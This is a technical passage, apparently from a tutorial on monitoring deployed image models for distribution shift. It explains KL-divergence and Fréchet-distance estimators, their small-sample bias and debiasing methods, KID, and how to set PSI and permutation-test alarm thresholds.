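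It also requires both covariance matrices to be invertible. A covariance matrix estimated from 200 images has at most 199 independent directions, so with 1,024 features its determinant is zero and the divergence is infinite, as it is with an empty bin. A feature that never varies in the reference set has the same effect. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of each matrix makes the divergence finite, but its value can then depend mostly on the constant, as it can with empty bins. If the reference features don't vary in some direction and the deployment mean moves by 0.1 along it, a constant of 0.001 makes the mean term 5 nats, and a constant of 0.000001 makes it 5,000.

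Even when the matrices are invertible, the estimate can be far too high. If two sets of 2,000 images have features drawn from the same 1,024-dimensional Gaussian, the formula gives a divergence of about 540 nats even though there is no shift, because the inverse of the estimated reference covariance is on average about twice as large as it should be. With 32 features, the formula would give about 0.28 nats. So it makes sense to reduce the number of features first, for instance by keeping the directions in which the reference data vary most, and to compare the result with values from unshifted windows of the same size.

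### Nearest neighbours and classifiers

Other estimators avoid the Gaussian assumption. One uses distances between individual feature vectors. For each of the m deployment vectors, let a_i be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other deployment vectors, and b_i the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the n reference vectors. The estimate that Zhao and Lai analyse is

KL(q ‖ p) ≈ (d/m) Σ_i ln(b_i / a_i) + ln(n / (m − 1)).

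Close neighbours indicate high density. In two dimensions, if the reference neighbours are twice as far away as the deployment neighbours, the circle containing them has four times the area. If the samples are the same size, the reference density there is about a quarter of the deployment density, and the log-ratio is ln 4. The last term corrects for unequal sample sizes. Exact duplicates in the window can make a_i zero and the estimate infinite, so a team should remove repeated images first.

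The factor d makes the estimate sensitive to small differences in distance when there are many features. With 1,024 features, reference neighbours that are just 1% further away on average add about 10 nats to the estimate. Zhao and Lai prove that, for smooth distributions with Gaussian-like tails, the bias shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/(d+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the size of the smaller sample. Halving this bound takes four times as much data with two features, and about 131,000 times as much with 32. They also show that no other method can do much better without stronger assumptions about the data.

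Another approach turns the problem into classification. A team labels reference vectors 0 and deployment vectors 1 and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If c(x) is the probability it gives that x came from deployment, then

q(x)/p(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] × (n/m).

Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over deployment vectors estimates KL(q ‖ p). The factor n/m is easy to forget. With 9,000 reference vectors, 1,000 deployment vectors and no shift, an ideal classifier outputs 0.1 for every vector. The odds are therefore 1/9, and multiplying by n/m = 9 gives the correct ratio of 1. The team should compute the average on vectors the classifier hasn't trained on, because a classifier that has memorised its training data will separate any two samples.

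*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites experiments in which these ratios were severely biased when the samples had very different sizes or the distributions overlapped poorly. Both conditions often occur in monitoring, where reference sets are usually much larger than windows. The classifier can work on raw inputs or features. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses logistic regression to estimate the ratio in a learned feature space.

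*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that the classifier approach typically works when the divergence is below about 20 nats but often becomes very inaccurate for larger shifts. Once the classifier separates the two samples perfectly, the data no longer show how different the distributions are, and reducing the error linearly takes exponentially more data. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) lists newer methods that address this with intermediate distributions between the two. The failure is mostly harmless for shift detection, because perfect separation already shows that there is a shift, even though its size remains unclear.

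### KL from diffusion models

Recent work in imaging estimates KL from diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. To do this, a model learns the score of the noisy images, meaning the direction in which to change the pixels so that the image becomes more probable. If two models have learned the scores s_q and s_p of two distributions, then

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ E‖s_q(x_σ) − s_p(x_σ)‖² σ dσ,

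where x_σ is an image from q with added noise of standard deviation σ, and the integral runs over all noise levels from zero up. In effect, the formula adds up how much the two models disagree about removing the noise.

In *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models*, Shoushtari, Chandler and colleagues (2025) extended this to cases where no clean images are available, such as MRI scans that record only part of the usual data to save time. They trained one model on photographs of faces and others on faces from artworks, animal faces and microscope images. Then they erased random patches of the photographs and estimated the divergences from what was left. The estimates stayed close to those from the intact photographs, and the artworks had the smallest estimated divergence even with the heaviest erasure. Their proof requires that the incomplete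 measurements together cover every part of the image. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the accuracy of the learned scores, as it does for *DIPHINE* (2026), a more general score-based estimator.

The main obstacle to using this method for monitoring is that it needs diffusion models of both the reference and the deployment data. Training one on a window of a few hundred images is hardly practical, though comparing two hospitals with large archives is more realistic. Such estimates also usually take many network evaluations, but the method in *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) accurately tracked the KL divergence between a fixed distribution and a drifting one with a single evaluation. Comparable methods were still unreliable with 50.

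*KLIP* (Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) detects unusual images in image reconstruction, for example when making a CT scan from X-rays taken at only 24 angles. It needs only one diffusion model, trained on normal images, because it computes the KL divergence between that model's prior and posterior. The prior is the model's distribution over images without the measurements, and the posterior is its distribution given the measurements. If the measurements move the posterior far from the prior, the divergence is large and the image is probably unusual.

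The model was trained on scans of healthy livers and tested on 100 healthy scans and the same scans with realistic artificial tumours. The divergence over the whole image barely distinguished the two sets, with an AUC of 0.60, because a small tumour has little effect on a divergence computed over mostly normal tissue. KLIP computes the divergence separately for small blocks of the image and only over part of the denoising process, which raised the AUC to 0.78. Two established anomaly detectors scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, even though they had the complete images.

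The best block size and time range depend on what KLIP is meant to detect. Kheirandish and colleagues chose them using artificial star shapes. Choosing them using the tumours instead raised the AUC to 0.87 for tumours but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.68 for stars. KLIP also scores one image at a time, so its KL divergence is not the divergence between a reference set and a deployment window, and it can miss a change in the mix of normal scans.

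### What a finite sample can guarantee

All these estimators can return large values, but the lower bound on KL that we can guarantee from a sample is fairly small. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that produce lower bounds on KL, such as "the divergence is at least 5 nats", and that are right with high probability whatever the two distributions are. They prove that such a bound is unlikely to exceed ln N, where N is the number of samples from the second distribution (for KL(q ‖ p), the number of reference images). If the method is right at least 99% of the time, its bound is at most ln N at least 96% of the time.

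The proof replaces the reference distribution p with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1 − 1/N and from the deployment distribution q with probability 1/N. Every outcome is at least 1/N times as probable under the mixture as under q, so the KL divergence of q from the mixture is at most ln N. But N draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of containing nothing from q, in which case they look exactly like draws from p. A method that is safe for the mixture therefore can't report more than ln N for p, even if the true divergence is infinite.

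With 1,000 reference images the limit is 6.9 nats, and with a million it is 13.8. Guaranteeing 100 nats would take about 10^43 images. The limit holds even if the deployment distribution is known exactly, so a longer deployment window doesn't raise it. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for n samples from each distribution, which is closer to the situation in monitoring.

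By the same argument, an empty bin does not prove that the divergence is infinite. Even if the true share of "unreadable" were 0.1%, it could easily be absent from 1,000 reference images. With that share, its term in the earlier example would be 0.01 ln 10, or only about 0.023.

Some popular neural estimators have the same limit. They train a network f to maximize E_q[f(x)] − ln E_p[e^f(x)], because the Donsker–Varadhan formula says that the largest possible value of this expression over all functions f is KL(q ‖ p). The second term averages exponentials, so its true value can depend mostly on a reference input too rare to appear in the sample. McAllester and Stratos found a misapplied inequality in an earlier proof that such an estimator needs only moderately large samples.

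The theorem allows estimates that rely on assumptions or lack guarantees. For example, the Gaussian formula can return hundreds of nats from 2,000 images, but any value above ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats, depends on the Gaussian assumption. A monitor can still detect a shift despite the limit, because it only has to establish that the divergence is greater than zero.

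## Computing the Fréchet distance on latent features

The Gaussian KL divergence depends on the inverse of a covariance matrix, which causes much of its trouble with small samples. The Fréchet distance uses the same means and covariances but needs no inverse. It measures how far the feature vectors would have to move to turn one dataset into the other, whereas KL divergence compares how probable each feature vector is in the two datasets.

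### Moving one Gaussian onto another

Suppose a single latent feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference data, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5 in deployment. Pair every reference value with a deployment value, and take the average squared gap within the pairs as the cost of moving one dataset onto the other. Wu shows how Fréchet worked out this cost in 1957. If X is the reference value in a pair, Y is the deployment value and r is the correlation between them, then

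E(X − Y)² = (μ_p − μ_q)² + σ_p² + σ_q² − 2rσ_pσ_q.

The means and standard deviations are the same however we pair the values, so only r can change. Random pairing gives r = 0 and a cost of 0.25 + 1 + 2.25 = 3.5. The cheapest pairing has the largest possible r. For two Gaussians this is 1, and we get it by pairing values at the same percentile, so that a reference value one standard deviation above its mean goes with a deployment value one standard deviation above its own mean. The last three terms then form a perfect square:

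d² = (μ_p − μ_q)² + (σ_p − σ_q)².

In the example, this is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Papers on FID usually call this squared quantity the Fréchet distance, although the actual distance is its square root.

For a single feature or score, a team can also do the pairing directly, without assuming a Gaussian. It sorts two samples of equal size, pairs their values in order, and averages the squared gaps. For reference scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and deployment scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0, so the average squared gap is about 0.033. Unlike a binned KL divergence, this number depends on how far the scores have moved.

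Sorting doesn't work for vectors of many features, but the Gaussian formula extends to them:

d² = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + tr[Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_p^(1/2) Σ_q Σ_p^(1/2))^(1/2)].

The square root of a matrix is the matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself. The last term replaces 2σ_pσ_q, and its trace is twice the largest total covariance between matching reference and deployment features that any pairing of the two datasets can produce. If both datasets vary along the same axes, the whole trace is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations along those axes.

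The formula can therefore detect changes in correlation. Suppose two features both have variance 1, and their correlation goes from 0.8 in the reference data to −0.8 in deployment. Each feature looks unchanged on its own. But the standard deviation falls from 1.34 to 0.45 along one diagonal and rises from 0.45 to 1.34 along the other, so the Fréchet distance is 0.89² + 0.89² = 1.6.

When the features aren't Gaussian, the formula still gives a lower bound on the Fréchet distance between their distributions. Wu credits this result to Gelbrich (1990), who proved that among all pairs of distributions with given means and covariances, the Gaussian pair has the smallest Fréchet distance. A positive value computed from the true means and covariances therefore proves that the distributions differ, but a value of zero shows only that their means and covariances match.

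### The calculation, step by step

1. Run the reference images and the images in the deployment window through the same frozen network, and save the features from the same layer.
2. Compute the mean vector and covariance matrix of each set. With 1,024 features, each covariance matrix contains 524,800 distinct numbers.
3. Multiply Σ_q on both sides by the square root of Σ_p, take the square root of the result, and add up its diagonal.
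4. Add the squared distance between the means to the traces of Σ_p and Σ_q, then subtract twice the sum from step 3.

The team needs to compute the reference mean and covariance only once, and can then compare new windows with them without keeping the reference images.

Most of the numerical problems come from step 3. Many programs take the square root of Σ_pΣ_q instead of the symmetric product in the formula. The two square roots have the same trace in exact arithmetic, but Σ_pΣ_q generally isn't symmetric, and rounding errors can give its square root imaginary parts. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) used double precision for this step and required the imaginary part to stay below 0.001. The symmetric product avoids the problem. A program can find its eigenvalues, set any that rounding has made slightly negative to zero, and add up their square roots.

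When a window has fewer images than features, its covariance matrix is singular, so the Gaussian KL divergence is infinite. The Fréchet distance stays finite because singular covariance matrices still have square roots. General-purpose square-root routines can fail on these matrices, and some programs then add a small constant to the diagonals of the covariance matrices. The eigenvalue method doesn't need this fix, and it can also be much faster for small windows. If the rows of a matrix Y are the features of 200 images minus their mean, the product of the two covariance matrices has the same non-zero eigenvalues as YΣ_pYᵀ/199, which has only 200 rows and columns.

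Wu notes that resizing methods and JPEG compression also affect FID, and that in extreme cases degrading the images further can even improve the score. This is another reason to process the reference and deployment images the same way.

### Inception's features or the model's own

FID is this formula applied to 2,048 features from Inception-v3. Using one fixed network lets researchers compare image generators on a common scale. Monitoring doesn't require that scale, and it can usually use the monitored model's own features with almost no overhead, since the model already computes them. Inception's features may also be sensitive to changes that don't affect the monitored model, or insensitive to changes that do.

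Inception also learned its features from everyday photographs. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Model-Based Synthetic Image Quality Metrics*, Bench and Thomas (2025) note that such features don't always work well on other kinds of images and that medical imaging researchers generally consider FID inadequate. They instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then tries to rebuild the image from it. Training one requires no labels, so a team can use its own images. The formula doesn't require a neural network. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026) applies it to numerical features made from event logs and calls the result the Fréchet Data Drift Score.

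Fréchet distances computed with different networks are not comparable. Bhat and colleagues used six networks to compare two halves of one collection of breast-tissue images, with 25,000 image tiles in each half. The distances ranged from 5.9 to 175.2. The number of features didn't explain which networks gave larger distances. Inception, with 2,048 features, gave 8.5, while a pathology network called Virchow2, with 1,280, gave the largest value. An FID threshold from a published paper therefore doesn't apply to another network's features.

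### Which shifts each measure weights most

Consider two uncorrelated features that both have mean 0 and variance 1 in the reference data. In deployment, the first has mean 0.5 and variance 2.25, and the second is unchanged. The Fréchet distance is 0.5² + (1.5 − 1)² = 0.50. The Gaussian formula for KL divergence gives 0.34 for KL(q ‖ p) and 0.18 for KL(p ‖ q). The two measures can differ far more than this when features have different scales.

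| Change from reference to deployment | Fréchet distance | KL(q ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moves by 0.5 and standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Same change, with all features multiplied by 10 | 50 | 0.34 |
| Mean moves by 0.1 where the standard deviation is 0.01 | 0.01 | 50 |
| Mean moves by 1 where the standard deviation is 10 | 1 | 0.005 |
| A feature with standard deviation 1 stops varying | 1 | infinite |

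The Fréchet distance measures the absolute size of a change, so the features with the largest values tend to dominate it, whereas KL divergence measures change relative to the reference spread. A monitor that uses the Fréchet distance could therefore miss a small but very unusual change in a feature that normally varies little, while one that uses KL divergence could raise an alarm over a tiny change in a feature that is almost constant.

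We can't tell from either weighting whether the model's predictions will change, because that depends on the final layer. If the final layer multiplies the quiet feature by 50, a shift of 0.1 in that feature changes the logit by 5, enough to raise a probability from 0.08 to 0.92. If the weight is 0.1, the same shift changes the logit by only 0.01.

The scale of latent features is also arbitrary. Dividing the final layer's weights by 10 would cancel the tenfold scaling in the table and leave all predictions unchanged. A retrained model may have larger or smaller features than the old one for no important reason, so a team should not reuse the old model's alarm threshold.

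Dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the reference data removes the units. Whitening also removes the correlations, so that the reference covariance becomes the identity matrix. After whitening, a shift in the mean adds exactly twice as much to the Fréchet distance as to KL(q ‖ p), and small changes in spread add about the same amount to both, so the two measures mostly agree about small shifts. However, whitening magnifies the directions with the least variance, where the reference covariance is hardest to estimate relative to its size. This makes the Fréchet distance less protected against noise in those directions.

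### Identical distributions do not score zero

The Fréchet distance can't be negative, so chance differences between two samples from the same distribution always push it up and never cancel out.

The effect is large even with thousands of images. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 10,000 images in each sample, FID was about 8.1 and still falling towards zero as the samples grew. In another comparison, with 25,000 images, the FID between two separate sets of real bedroom photographs was 2.49.

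Bench and Thomas got a Fréchet distance of 25.9 between the two halves of a set of 3,929 dog photographs, using 256 autoencoder features. Adding slight noise to the first half raised the distance only to 29.2, so most of the 29.2 was there before they added the noise. Replacing the dogs with photographs of other things raised it to 143.9. Sampling chance may not explain all of the 25.9, because the halves would contain different mixes of breeds if the files were sorted by breed.

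A simple case shows where the bias comes from. Suppose the d features are Gaussian and uncorrelated with variance 1, the reference set is very large, and the deployment window contains m images with no shift. The average Fréchet distance is then approximately

d/m + d(d + 1)/(4m).

The first term comes from errors in the estimated means and the second from errors in the estimated covariances. With 1,024 features and 10,000 images, the means contribute about 0.1 and the covariances about 26. The covariances contribute more because there are over half a million of them, each with a small error. A reference set of n images adds the same two terms with n in place of m. If the reference set has 10,000 images and the window has 200, almost all of the bias comes from the window, so collecting more reference images will hardly reduce it.

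Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the bias. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the standard deviation of repeated estimates was below 0.5, even though the estimates were about 8 too high. Bińkowski and colleagues warn that this low variance may mislead people into thinking they have found the true value.

Comparing windows of equal size helps but doesn't guarantee equal bias. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) computed FID for two image generators with the same design but separate training runs, and which one scored better depended on the number of images. In monitoring, the distance estimate for a hospital with more varied images can have a larger bias than the estimate for one with more uniform images, so ranking hospitals by Fréchet distance could give the wrong order even with equal windows.

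Bhat and colleagues propose dividing each distance by the distance between two unshifted samples of the same size. They used this ratio to compare their own tissue images with a public collection of breast cancer slides. Three networks, including Inception, gave ratios of 16 to 17, and three large pathology networks gave ratios of 7 to 8. Dividing reduced the relative spread between networks (the standard deviation divided by the mean) from 0.99 to 0.42. Subtracting the unshifted distance instead barely reduced the spread, because the networks' distances were still on different scales.

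The ratio is useful for comparing networks, but it depends on the sample size. The unshifted distance shrinks as the samples grow, so the ratio for a real shift rises even though the shift itself hasn't changed. If the unshifted distance comes entirely from sampling chance, a ratio of 16 with 25,000 images would become about 31 with 50,000. The ratio therefore measures the size of a shift only if the sample size is fixed.

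### Estimating and removing the bias

Chong and Forsyth found that the FID of m images is nearly linear in 1/m. They compute FID on 15 subsamples of different sizes, fit a straight line to the results, and extend it to 1/m = 0 to estimate the FID of an infinite sample, which they call FID∞.

Suppose the true distance is 2 and the bias for a sample of m images is 6,000/m. On average, a sample of 1,000 images gives 8 and a separate sample of 2,000 gives 5. Doubling the second value and subtracting the first cancels the bias and gives the true distance, 2 × 5 − 8 = 2, so we don't need to know the 6,000.

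Chong and Forsyth also reduce the noise by choosing evenly spread random inputs for the generator. A monitor can't do this because it doesn't control which images arrive.

The line is not perfectly straight, however. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out how much error remains, assuming Gaussian features and a known reference distribution, with no variance above 1 in any direction and means at most 1 apart. The bias of the usual estimate can be of order d²/m, so making it small may take on the order of d² images, or about a million for 1,024 features. FID∞ removes the term in 1/m but can leave a bias of order d³/m². More elaborate extrapolations remove further terms.

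In one test on simulated data with 5,000 features and 100,000 samples, the true distance was 5, but the usual estimate averaged 37.9. A straight-line extrapolation overcorrected to −9.1, which is impossible for a distance. Removing the next term of the bias as well gave 6.9.

Chen and colleagues' own method, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), averaged 4.9. It avoids the bias that comes from squaring a noisy estimate. Suppose a feature's true mean is zero and a sample average is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Its square is 0.01 either way, when the correct value is zero. The product of the averages of two separate samples is 0.01 half the time and −0.01 the other half, so the errors cancel on average. RTD first roughly estimates the covariance from some of the data. It then writes the remaining error as a series of products and estimates each product from separate batches.

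RTD needs a number of images proportional to d, while the usual estimate needs a number proportional to d². Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on RTD's scaling by more than a constant factor. They also tested the methods on images from seven generators trained on ImageNet. The true distances are unknown, so the table shows the average error relative to RTD estimates from 300,000 images, using Inception features. VALE₂ is an extrapolation that removes two terms of the bias and gives more weight to the less noisy subsamples.

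| Method | Remaining bias, at most of order | Error with 50,000 images | Error with 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate | d²/m | 0.63 | 3.59 |
| FID∞ | d³/m² | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| VALE₂ | d⁴/m³ | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| RTD | negligible | 0.08 | 101.6 |

At 50,000 images, RTD had the lowest error against reference values from its own estimates, which might favour it, and also against those from the usual estimate or FID∞. VALE₂ did slightly better with features from another network, DINOv2. RTD failed at 10,000 images, probably because the splitting leaves too few images in each batch for 2,048 features. VALE₂ looks like the safer choice for samples of that size.

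### Windows of a few hundred images

Monitoring windows are usually far smaller than these samples. With 1,024 features and 200 images, none of the corrections is reliable, because the theory behind them requires at least about as many images as features. Chen and colleagues' lower bound implies that, in the worst case their assumptions allow, even the best possible method needs at least 800 images to get within 0.1 of the true distance two times out of three. The actual requirement is probably much higher.

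The uncorrected value is mostly bias. For 1,024 uncorrelated Gaussian features with variance 1, a window of 200 unshifted images has an average Fréchet distance of about 1,170. A real shift that moved the mean of every feature by half a standard deviation would add only 256.

The measure can still detect shift, because an alarm depends on how a window compares with unshifted windows of the same size. A bound in Chen and colleagues' proof implies that the standard deviation of the distance between unshifted windows would be less than 5 in this example, so a rise of 256 would be obvious. But the distance itself would be a very misleading estimate of how far the data have moved. Unlike the features in the example, real features usually have most of their variance in a few directions, which makes the bias smaller relative to the total. They also tend to cluster by class, and the mix of classes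 in 200 images varies by chance, so unshifted windows differ more from one another.

The bias grows roughly with the square of the number of features, so using fewer features reduces it quickly. Bench and Thomas limited their autoencoder to 256 features to keep the calculation stable. A team with an existing network can use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the reference features vary most, and keep only the first few. If it keeps 32 and scales them to variance 1, an unshifted window of 200 images gives a Fréchet distance of about 1.5 on average, and moving every mean by half a standard deviation adds 8. With 10 directions, the unshifted distance is only about 0.2. The team should choose the directions once, from the reference data, so that every window goes through the same calculation.

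However, the monitor can't detect a shift in the discarded directions, where the reference data vary least and the KL divergence would be most sensitive.

Another option is to keep all 1,024 features but ignore their correlations, adding up the squared differences between means and between standard deviations. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, the bias is then about 1.5d/m, or 7.7 for a window of 200 images. This is far below 1,170, but the distance would be zero for the earlier example in which a correlation changed from 0.8 to −0.8.

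### The Kernel Inception Distance

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) as an alternative that avoids both the bias and the Gaussian assumption. It is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two sets of Inception features, with the similarity of two feature vectors x and y defined as

k(x, y) = (xᵀy/d + 1)³.

KID is the average similarity between different images in the reference set, plus the average similarity between different images in the deployment window, minus twice the average similarity between a reference image and a deployment image. If the two sets come from the same distribution, all three averages have the same expected value, so the expected KID is zero. The first two averages exclude each image's similarity to itself because including it would raise them and bring back a bias.

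In the CIFAR-10 comparison, KID was essentially zero with 2,000 images, while FID was still far too high with 10,000. Bińkowski and colleagues prove that no correction can make FID unbiased for every distribution. Because its similarity function is cubic, KID also responds to differences in skewness, which the Fréchet distance does not measure. KID can still miss a difference between two distributions if all products of up to three features have the same averages in both.

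The same calculation works on the monitored model's own features, although the name KID then no longer strictly applies. For small samples, it needs fewer operations than the standard Fréchet calculation. With two samples of m images and d features per image, the number of operations grows with m²d, compared with md² + d³ for the Fréchet calculation. For 200 images per sample and 1,024 features, that is about 40 million operations compared with 1.3 billion. KID needs more operations for large samples, and Bińkowski and colleagues recommend averaging it over several smaller subsets.

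KID, like the Fréchet distance, depends on the scale of the features, so it makes sense to standardise them first using the reference data. KID is unbiased, but its variance is relatively high, which Chong and Forsyth suggest is why few researchers have adopted it. Unshifted windows give values scattered on both sides of zero, so a small positive KID from 200 images may be due entirely to chance.

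## Setting the alarm threshold and locating the change

In the three-class X-ray example, the PSI between the reference and deployment shares was 0.117. Whether a team should act on that value depends partly on sample size. If the two sets of shares come from 100 predictions each, chance alone produces a PSI this large about one time in 18. With 1,000 predictions each, it almost never does. To turn a distance into an alarm, the team needs the null distribution, which is the distribution of values the distance takes when only sampling chance is at work, and a threshold that those values seldom exceed.

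### The usual cut-offs for PSI

Most users of PSI skip this step and apply a fixed rule of thumb:

- under 0.10, little change and no action;
- from 0.10 to 0.25, moderate change that deserves a closer look;
- 0.25 and over, a large change that may require rebuilding the model.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these numbers to a 1994 text by Lewis on credit scoring, which used them in an example without tying them to a sample size. They simulated a bank applying the rule to scores in ten equally common bins. With 50 borrowers and no shift, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of the simulations. With 500 borrowers and a real shift whose true PSI was 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03%.

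Potgieter and colleagues count both results against the rule. The 24% is clearly a failure, since a bank would often rebuild a sound model. The 0.03% is weaker evidence against the rule, because an accurate estimate of a PSI of 0.1 should stay below 0.25. Whether a shift of that size should trigger a rebuild is a matter of judgement, and the cut-offs provide no basis for deciding.

### Calibrating PSI and KL divergence

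Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, set out to connect the cut-offs to error rates, and later work with Joshua Naranjo produced a usable rule. Suppose there are r classes, n reference predictions and m deployment predictions. If nothing has changed and the samples are large,

nm/(n + m) × PSI

follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of r − 1 squared, independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so its average is r − 1.

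The rule works because, for small differences, PSI is close to the sum of (q_i − p_i)²/p_i, and without a shift each difference is sampling error. These errors shrink as the samples grow, and the factor nm/(n + m) cancels this effect. The count is r − 1 rather than r because the shares add up to one, so the last share follows from the others.

With three classes, the statistic exceeds 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time. For the X-ray example with 100 predictions on each side, the factor is 50 and the statistic is 5.8, just under the limit. With 1,000 on each side, the statistic is 58, far above the limit. Even a PSI of 0.01, which counts as little change under the rule of thumb, gives a statistic of 50 when there are 10,000 predictions on each side.

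Dividing the chi-square limit by nm/(n + m) gives the PSI at which an alarm should go off. For ten bins and a 5% false-alarm rate, Ba lists values that include these:

| Reference predictions | Deployment predictions | PSI needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.338 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.254 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.102 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.034 |

So 0.10 and 0.25 are reasonable 5% thresholds for a few combinations of sample sizes and wrong for the rest.

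Ba extends the calibration to other divergences. PSI is the sum of two KL divergences that are nearly equal when the shift is small, so the statistic for KL divergence is 2nm/(n + m) × KL. Jensen–Shannon divergence is about an eighth of PSI, so its multiplier is 8nm/(n + m).

Multiplying PSI by m alone is a common mistake, correct only if the reference set is so large that its sampling error is negligible. Ba calculates that with five classes and samples of equal size, this mistake raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%, and simulations gave a similar rate.

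The chi-square law also explains why KL divergences over many classes can look alarming even without a shift. Take a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes and 10,000 predictions on each side. With no shift, the statistic averages 999. Dividing by 2nm/(n + m), which is 10,000, gives an average KL divergence of about 0.1. The average PSI is about 0.2, which is inside the "moderate change" band. The 5% threshold for KL is about 0.107, only slightly above the average, because the random errors mostly even out over so many classes.

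By a standard rule, the chi-square law is reliable only if every class has an expected count of at least five in both samples. This example is close to that minimum, with about ten predictions per class, and a real classifier with 1,000 classes will usually have many classes below it. In that case, a team can simulate the null distribution instead. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The team draws m simulated predictions using the reference shares as probabilities, computes the PSI between these and the reference, and repeats this many times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the results exceed. This method treats the reference shares as exact, so if the reference set is small, the team should also draw a simulated reference sample each time.

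### Permutation tests for the Fréchet distance

The null distribution of the Fréchet distance depends on the covariance of the features and on how far they are from Gaussian. A team would have to estimate both, so no short table of limits works for every network. It is easier to estimate the null distribution directly by computing distances between samples of unshifted data.

A permutation test does this by shuffling:

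1. Compute the Fréchet distance between the n reference vectors and the m deployment vectors.
2. Put all n + m vectors into one pool and shuffle them.
3. Call the first n "reference" and the remaining m "deployment", and compute the distance again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times.
5. Count the shuffled distances that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

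If 12 of the 999 shuffled distances are at least as large as the observed distance, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 1.3%, and a test at the 5% level raises an alarm.

If there is no shift and the vectors are independent, it doesn't matter which ones came from deployment, so the real distance is equally likely to have any rank. This argument doesn't assume the vectors are Gaussian, and it also holds for KID or any other distance between two samples. The ranking also accounts for the upward bias in small samples, because the shuffled distances have the same bias.

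The drawback is the amount of computation. With 1,024 features and 200 images in each sample, a standard Fréchet calculation takes roughly 1.3 billion operations, so 999 shuffles take over a trillion. The team has to repeat the shuffles for every new window.

### Thresholds from resampled reference windows

A cheaper method computes the threshold once, before deployment. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*, use it in DriftLens, a monitor that applies the Fréchet distance to a classifier's own features. The procedure is as follows:

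1. Compute the reference mean and covariance from one set of normal data.
2. Draw a window of m images at random from a second set of normal data, and compute its distance from the reference.
3. Repeat this many times and sort the distances.
4. Use a high percentile as the threshold, such as the 99th for a false-alarm rate of 1% per window.
5. In deployment, compute one distance for each window of m images and compare it with the threshold.

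The example settings for DriftLens use 1,000 random windows of 1,000 items each, and each window gives one distance. Ten of these distances exceed the 99th percentile, which is enough to estimate it. But 1,000 windows are too few to estimate a threshold that should be crossed by chance only once in 10,000 windows.

In the example code, DriftLens computes the reference from training data and draws the random windows from test data. The usual gap between training images and new images is then included in every distance measured without a shift, so it doesn't cause false alarms on the first day. The code draws images with replacement, so an image can appear in a window more than once. Without replacement, windows of 1,000 images drawn from a pool of 2,000 would each contain half the pool. The variance of their means would be only about half that of means from truly new windows, and the threshold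 would be too low.

*Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy (2024)* sets its threshold from past distances between samples from the same short stretch of data, at a level such as 5%. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* instead uses the mean of its scores plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and chooses the multiple by experiment. A percentile is safer because distances tend to have a long upper tail. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean gives a false-alarm rate of 0.13% for a Gaussian, but about 1.8% for a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom.

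The random windows must be the same size as the deployment windows, since the bias of the Fréchet distance depends on sample size. In the earlier example with 32 features, unshifted windows of 200 images have an average distance of about 1.5, and a 5% threshold would be about 1.6. A window from a quiet weekend might contain only 100 images, which would raise the average distance to about 3 even without a shift, and the monitor would raise an alarm nearly every time. With 1,000 images the average is only 0.3, so a shift could add 1.2 to the distance and still go unnoticed. If traffic varies, the team can wait until a window has 200 images, or prepare separate thresholds for several sizes.

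### Many features and many windows

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. A monitor that tests each of Inception's 2,048 features at this level will flag about 102 of them on average when nothing has changed. A single test run every hour will give about eight false alarms a week. Ba points out that even one test a week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 2,048 features, a feature is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.05/2,048, or about 0.000024. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, however the features depend on one another. If they are strongly correlated, the chance is lower and the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

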